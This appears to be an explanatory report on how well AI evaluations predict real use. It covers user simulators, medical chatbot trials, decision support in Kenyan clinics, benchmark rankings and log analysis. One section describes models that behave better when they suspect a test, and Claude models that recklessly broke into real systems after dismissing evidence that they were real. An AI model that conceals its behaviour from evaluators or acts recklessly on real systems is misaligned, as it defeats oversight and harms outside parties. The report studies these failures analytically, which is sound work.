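In most large tests that let a model ask questions, another language model answers them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Princeton also used. The people were paid volunteers who played customers according to written instructions, and three separate groups of them covered all the tasks. People and simulators dealt with the same customer-service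 agent.

The simulators differed from people in four main ways:

- They were too cooperative and wrote in a uniform style.
- They gave complete information early.
- They showed little real uncertainty.
- When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else instead of objecting.

#### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine these differences into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores for simulators that are more like people. It is the average of six parts. The first four cover behaviour: communication style, how much information the user gives at a time, clarification, and reactions to errors. For each feature $m$ of behaviour, such as politeness, they compare the simulator's value $M_m$ with the people's value $H_m$:

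$$\text{Dice}_m=100\times\frac{2\min(M_m,H_m)}{M_m+H_m}$$

If people expressed uncertainty in 20% of messages and a simulator did so in 5%, the score would be 100 × 10/25 = 40. Each behavioural part of the index is the average of several such scores.

The fifth part measures whether the agent succeeds about as often with the simulator as with people. The researchers sort the $N$ tasks into five groups by difficulty, with $n_b$ tasks in group $b$, and compare the agent's success rates:

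$$E=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)-\hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\rvert$$

The sixth part of the index compares automatic ratings of the agent with people's ratings of the same conversations. It equals $100(1-E)$, where $E$ is the average error as a fraction of the rating scale.

The table shows the results for the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, and for GPT-4o. The scores for people show how closely the three groups resembled one another.

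| Part | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. Training models to imitate users or human-like behaviour didn't guarantee realism either. The four models trained this way scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

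A single index can mislead someone who needs a simulator for one purpose. GPT-4o's style was much less human than DeepSeek's, but the agent's success rate with GPT-4o was slightly closer to its rate with real people. Testers measuring how often an agent succeeds should give most weight to the success-rate part of the index, while those studying how it deals with angry customers should look at style and reactions to errors.

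#### Which way is the score biased?

The index doesn't show the direction of a bias, because a simulator can get the same score for being too polite or too rude. Zhou and colleagues report separately that simulators create an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than with people. A likely reason is that an agent doesn't have to ask for details when the customer states them all at the start. The size of the effect depends on the simulator, and GPT-4o's success-rate score was close to the level of agreement between groups of people.

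Some of the differences could bias a score the other way. If a simulator moves on after a wrong booking instead of objecting as a person might, the agent loses a chance to correct it. Testers can also make simulators less helpful than real people. The simulated patient in EviMed reveals at most two facts per reply, though a worried real patient might volunteer five.

Using the same simulator in the clean and degraded conditions removes part of the bias from the measured drop, but it doesn't help when the simulator cancels out the degradation. If a tester deletes a return date from the request and the simulated customer immediately mentions it, the agent will seem to handle missing information well even though it never asked for any.

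The comparison covers only customer service, so simulated patients may differ from real ones in other ways. The human participants were also playing a part, with no trip or money at stake. Real customers might be less patient, which would make the simulators even less realistic than the comparison suggests.

### Checks for any test

A reader can first check which answers the exact prompt permits. If "see a doctor today" isn't an option, or the system can't ask a question, the score may depend on how the system handles that restriction. A required confidence rating may not indicate whether an answer is right. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), which also prescribed four levels, 95.6% of confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 missed emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's confidence didn't predict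 whether it was right once they accounted for differences between cases.

Low scores can also appear when models don't have to choose a triage level. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a later blinded test on respiratory questions, apparently gave models that freedom, since it had a category for responses with no explicit recommendation. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The cases and models differ from those in the earlier studies, so these figures can't show how much the format matters.

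The next check is whether the testers used the product or only the model behind it. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a suicide crisis line, which a test through the developer interface may miss. For one patient who had thought of a method of suicide, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Both versions used the same answer rules, so those rules alone can't explain the difference.

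The January results may also not apply to later versions of ChatGPT. In June 2026, OpenAI said the free default model performed about as well as its frontier models on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). In July, a version that can connect to medical records began reaching US users (OpenAI, 2026, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*).

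Who wrote the messages also matters, since small changes in wording can alter a case. A physician compared Fraile Navarro and colleagues' 60 rewritten messages with the originals and found that 8 had changed the content or apparent urgency and needed replacing. Unlike real messages, neither set was written by patients who were ill and unsure which symptoms mattered.

Finally, readers should check who graded the answers and whether anyone checked the grading. Free-text answers need interpretation, unlike single-letter ones, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues' two judge models disagreed on 11.5% of the answers to the rewritten messages. The physician labelled a deliberately difficult sample, and the team then re-examined 15 contested answers. For all 15, the physician agreed with at least one judge about what the model had recommended, but thought the official range included the right level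 of care for only 6. Some of the apparent errors in that sample may therefore be disagreements between doctors about how urgent the case was.

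## Do clean benchmark scores predict behaviour in deployment?

A test with a fair format and careful graders can still poorly predict how a system behaves once people rely on it. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts performance in the setting of interest. Someone who cites a benchmark score may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
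|---|---|
| The test puts systems in the right order | Results for many systems, both on the test and in use |
| The test forecasts the level of performance | The same measure of success on the test and in use, for cases typical of that use |
| The test forecasts which failures will occur | Records of individual cases from both, detailed enough to compare the errors |

Suppose three booking agents score 90%, 80% and 70% on a test, then serve 60%, 50% and 40% of real customers correctly. The test scores rank the agents correctly, but a company that expected the best agent to serve nine customers in ten correctly would find that it served only six. A score can also mislead when it matches the success rate in deployment, because the failures may be of different kinds. An agent that scores 90% in both settings might fail on the test by refusing requests needlessly and fail in use by issuing wrong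 refunds.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which good test results didn't carry over to deployment. One is a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj blame convenient measures that stand in for the real goal, tests that cover only the short term, and averages that hide failures in particular groups. Because all 28 cases are failures, they can't be used to estimate how often good scores do carry over.

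### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the University of Oxford that measured how much performance falls when ordinary people use a model that does well alone. The researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

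The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly relied on internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. For the clean comparison, the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
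| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, at least 60 percentage points more than people with chatbots did. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots. The groups didn't differ significantly in their choice of action.

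The 60-point drop was in naming the condition, which matters less than choosing the right action. Someone with a sudden, severe headache needs to get to hospital but doesn't need to know what the condition is called. Average accuracy in choosing an action fell from 56.3% to under 44.2%, a drop of about 12 points, and the models alone were already wrong in almost half of cases. When naming conditions, a model that lists several also has more chances to include a right one than the participants, who listed only 1.33 on average.

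#### Where the conversations broke down

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 69% of conversations on average, which accounts for about 26 of the 60 points lost. The other 34 or more were lost between the chatbots' suggestions and the participants' final answers.

Missing facts explain part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant with gallstones who reported severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came. The chatbot suggested indigestion. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the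 other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants then had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots named 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were right, barely better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest.

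Bean told reporters that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of how much doctors can learn this way. For 66 of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis made from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis.

#### Exam questions and simulated patients as forecasts

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. For one, they selected 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models' exam scores were higher than the participants' scores in 56 of 60 comparisons, and the two sets of scores were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the participants using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

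The second test replaced each participant with a language model, in 300 conversations. These simulated users did much better than people, picking the right action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated users were either all right or all wrong about the action.

Results from simulated users did little to predict which scenarios people would find hard. With GPT-4o, if simulated users chose the right action 30 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, real people did so only about 10 points more often. For naming conditions, simulated users' results had no relationship to people's. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tests also did better with simulated users than with people.

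The trial is therefore strong evidence that these tests misjudged both the level of performance and the scenarios where people would fail. It is weak evidence about whether the tests rank models correctly, because with only three models, a useless test would get the order right one time in six. The participants weren't ill, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues think newer models would score higher on benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit.

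### AMIE with real patients

Google's AMIE, which outscored physicians in consultations with actors, leads the conversation instead of leaving patients to decide what to mention. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a text version at a primary care clinic in Boston. This version ran on Gemini 2.5, a newer model than those in the Oxford trial. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before their urgent-care appointments. AMIE asked about their complaint and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. Their doctor received the transcript and a summary. Eight weeks later, three internists used the patients' records to establish the final diagnoses.

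Among the 98 patients who went to their appointments, AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one, or something very close, in 90% of cases. The final diagnosis was in the top three in 75% and first in 56%. In the acted text consultations of August 2026, AMIE ranked the right diagnosis first in 90% of cases. The versions of AMIE and the cases differed, so the gap may not be due to real patients. But the acted result would have been a poor predictor of AMIE's accuracy at this clinic.

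The clinic study's results look much better than Oxford's, partly because they measure the conditions AMIE listed rather than the conditions participants named. AMIE's list is more comparable to what the Oxford chatbots suggested. Those chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, suggesting about two conditions in each, and AMIE had the final diagnosis in its top three in 75% of cases. The clinic study didn't test whether patients could tell which of AMIE's suggestions was right, the step where the Oxford participants lost the most accuracy.

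Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own doctors, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had more information, since they could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's transcript.

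The transcript may also have made AMIE look more accurate. The doctors could read AMIE's suggested diagnoses before making their own, and in 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis. In those cases, any suggestion the doctor adopted would count as correct. AMIE did somewhat better in those 52 cases than in the rest, though they may have been easier.

#### No safety stops

A supervising physician watched every chat on a shared screen and could stop it for any of four reasons, including a risk of clinical harm. No chat had to be stopped. The supervisor interjected in three cases, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation.

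A hundred chats are too few to rule out an occasional dangerous one. If the true rate of safety stops is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ chats is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

so a true rate of up to about 3% is compatible with the result. At a clinic with 1,000 such chats a year, that would mean as many as 30 stops.

The patients were also a selected group. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, so the study does not show whether AMIE would send an emergency patient to hospital, which was the main issue in the dispute over ChatGPT Health. The study also excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints, and people without a laptop or desktop computer. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent-care visits during the study, and participants were younger than its usual patients.

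Every patient used AMIE, so there was no control arm to show whether it improved their care. Doctors who had read AMIE's material completed 44 surveys and called the preparation helpful in 75% of them, but these surveys cover fewer than half the patients.

The study did reveal a weakness that examinations with actors as patients had missed. Fewer than half the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Actors, who have no private medical information to protect, gave higher ratings in earlier studies.

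### Decision support in Kenyan clinics

Two studies in Kenya measured what happens when a model advises clinicians during ordinary visits. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool that runs on GPT-4o. The tool checks the clinician's notes at set points in a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must read a red warning before continuing.

Michigan Public (2026) reports on an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. Njeri, the clinician, says that without the tool she would have missed it and sent the child home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. This single case shows that the tool can help, but not how often it does.

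Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Among these clinicians' patients, 3.8% later said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. Chance could explain that difference. Staff from Penda and OpenAI ran the study.

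A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and analysed 9,347 patients. Clinicians with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic treated 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the controls.

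Better decisions may not visibly change outcomes. Prescribing the wrong drug is a bad decision even if the illness clears up by itself. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that the tool prevented about 55 diagnostic errors and 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. In the trial, only about 20 patients per 1,000 had a treatment failure, so most of those errors can't have led to one.

The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care, since reviewers judged the decisions from the notes. Among feverish patients, 42% received the correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it, which is no sign of improvement. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool leads to between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients.

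The effect of good advice also depends on whether people act on it. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Testing GPT-4o alone could have predicted the quality of the warnings, but not how clinicians would respond.

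### Does a ranking hold on new tasks?

Researchers have mostly studied whether agents' scores on one set of test tasks carry over to another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition in which 149 teams entered agents for industrial maintenance. The teams could see their scores on public tasks, and the organisers then ran the agents on hidden ones. A rank correlation compares the ranking on the public tasks with the ranking on the hidden tasks. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

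In the planning part, the correlation between public and hidden results was 0.69 across 20 teams, so the public ranking was a useful guide to the hidden one. But hidden scores were 11.3 points lower on average, so the public results predicted teams' order better than their scores. In the part where agents carried out the tasks, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, but the data are compatible with anything from −0.64 to 0.45. This is only weak evidence that the public ranking did not predict the hidden results.

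Changing the kind of task can lower scores far more. Patel and colleagues cite a test of agents that predict equipment failures, where the pass rate was 84.1% for bearings and 42.7% for motors. When the requests were as vague as those of real operators, the pass rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6%. Deliberate degradation can also change how models rank. In Xu and colleagues' results for APEX-Agents, the rank correlation between clean and degraded scores is 0.65, and the model with the best clean score drops to seventh of ten.

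Patel and colleagues propose ranking agents by how well their position holds on unseen tasks, and not only by their average score. They would test this in three ways:

- Hold back a random sample of the tasks.
- Rank agents on some types of equipment and test them on another, such as chillers first and hydraulic pumps later.
- Reword the requests, rename the equipment, shift the dates or add irrelevant details.

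Each agent $c$ would then receive the score

$$PV(c)=\alpha\,\bar Y_c-\beta\,\sigma_c-\gamma\,\text{IQR}_c$$

Here $\bar Y_c$ is its average on the original tasks, $\sigma_c$ is how much its rank varies across the three tests, and $\text{IQR}_c$ is the spread of its scores on individual tasks. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are still to be determined.

The proposal would reveal agents whose high scores depend on one set of tasks. But $\sigma_c$ penalises an agent for rising in the ranking as much as for falling, even though a company might be happy with an agent that does better on unfamiliar equipment. The score is also based only on rankings, so the best agent could still be too unreliable to use. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking their rankings to outcomes in deployed systems, such as how often operators override an agent, so for now the method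 predicts only performance on other tests.

### What full run logs reveal

Two agents can have the same score and fail in different ways. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes a branch of the code both fail the task, but the second does much more harm. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend examining the full record of each run, including the instructions, the agent's actions, the tools' outputs and the grading.

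They did this for 13 models on the airline part of τ-bench and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had a reference answer that broke the airline's own policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the share that an average model solved in all five runs from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that an average model had solved only 1.6% of the removed tasks in all five runs. The search began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so it could have removed some that were hard but fair, though the researchers checked each one by hand.

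In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but in the logs, customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade about four times as often. An airline whose customers often argue would do much better with Gemini. Kirgis and colleagues expect the more persuadable models to fail badly in real use. This is plausible, but they didn't compare their forecast with records from a real airline.

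A log can run to a million tokens, so evaluators use language models to read it, and these models can misjudge what they read. Kirgis and colleagues advise checking a sample of the models' judgments against human ones, ideally on logs that weren't used to write the models' instructions. They argue that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task, so a model that fails at the task can still read the log competently.

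### When models misjudge whether a situation is real

A test score is a poor forecast if the model behaves differently when it believes that somebody is testing it. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was under evaluation. Let $r_T$ be the rate at which a model breaks a rule when it suspects a test, $r_N$ the rate when it doesn't, and $s$ the share of runs in which it has the suspicion. The observed rate is

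$$s\,r_T+(1-s)\,r_N$$

Suppose $r_T$ is 1% and $r_N$ is 10%. If the model suspects a test in 80% of test runs, the testers see violations in 2.8% of them. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real tasks, the violation rate in deployment is about 9.6%, more than three times as high.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so $r_T$ and $r_N$ may be equal. Testers can check by comparing its behaviour on pairs of tasks that differ only in the signs that a task is artificial.

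Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

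These incidents weaken the common excuse for bad results in simulations that the model would behave better if the consequences were real. That would be reassuring only if the model could reliably tell simulations from real situations.

### Gathering evidence in supervised use

Deployment can provide some of the missing evidence if people check the system's decisions closely at first and relax the checks in stages. Utah began a pilot of this kind on October 5, 2026. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

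| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

Unlike a benchmark, the pilot involves real patients, who describe their own skin and may leave things out. The early stages limit the harm from mistakes while showing what they are and how often they happen. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the same calculation as for AMIE. After 500 cases without a serious error, the upper bound falls to 0.6%.

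Those limits cover only errors that a physician can find in the file. Some acne creams are unsafe during pregnancy, but if the AI never asks whether a patient is pregnant, the prescription may look correct. Following up with patients would catch some of these cases. Physicians may also be more willing to approve a doubtful treatment the AI has chosen than to choose it themselves. Having some physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice would measure this.

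Rare errors become harder to find when fewer cases are checked. If one prescription in 1,000 is seriously wrong and a physician checks 20 a week, it will take about a year on average to find the first serious error.
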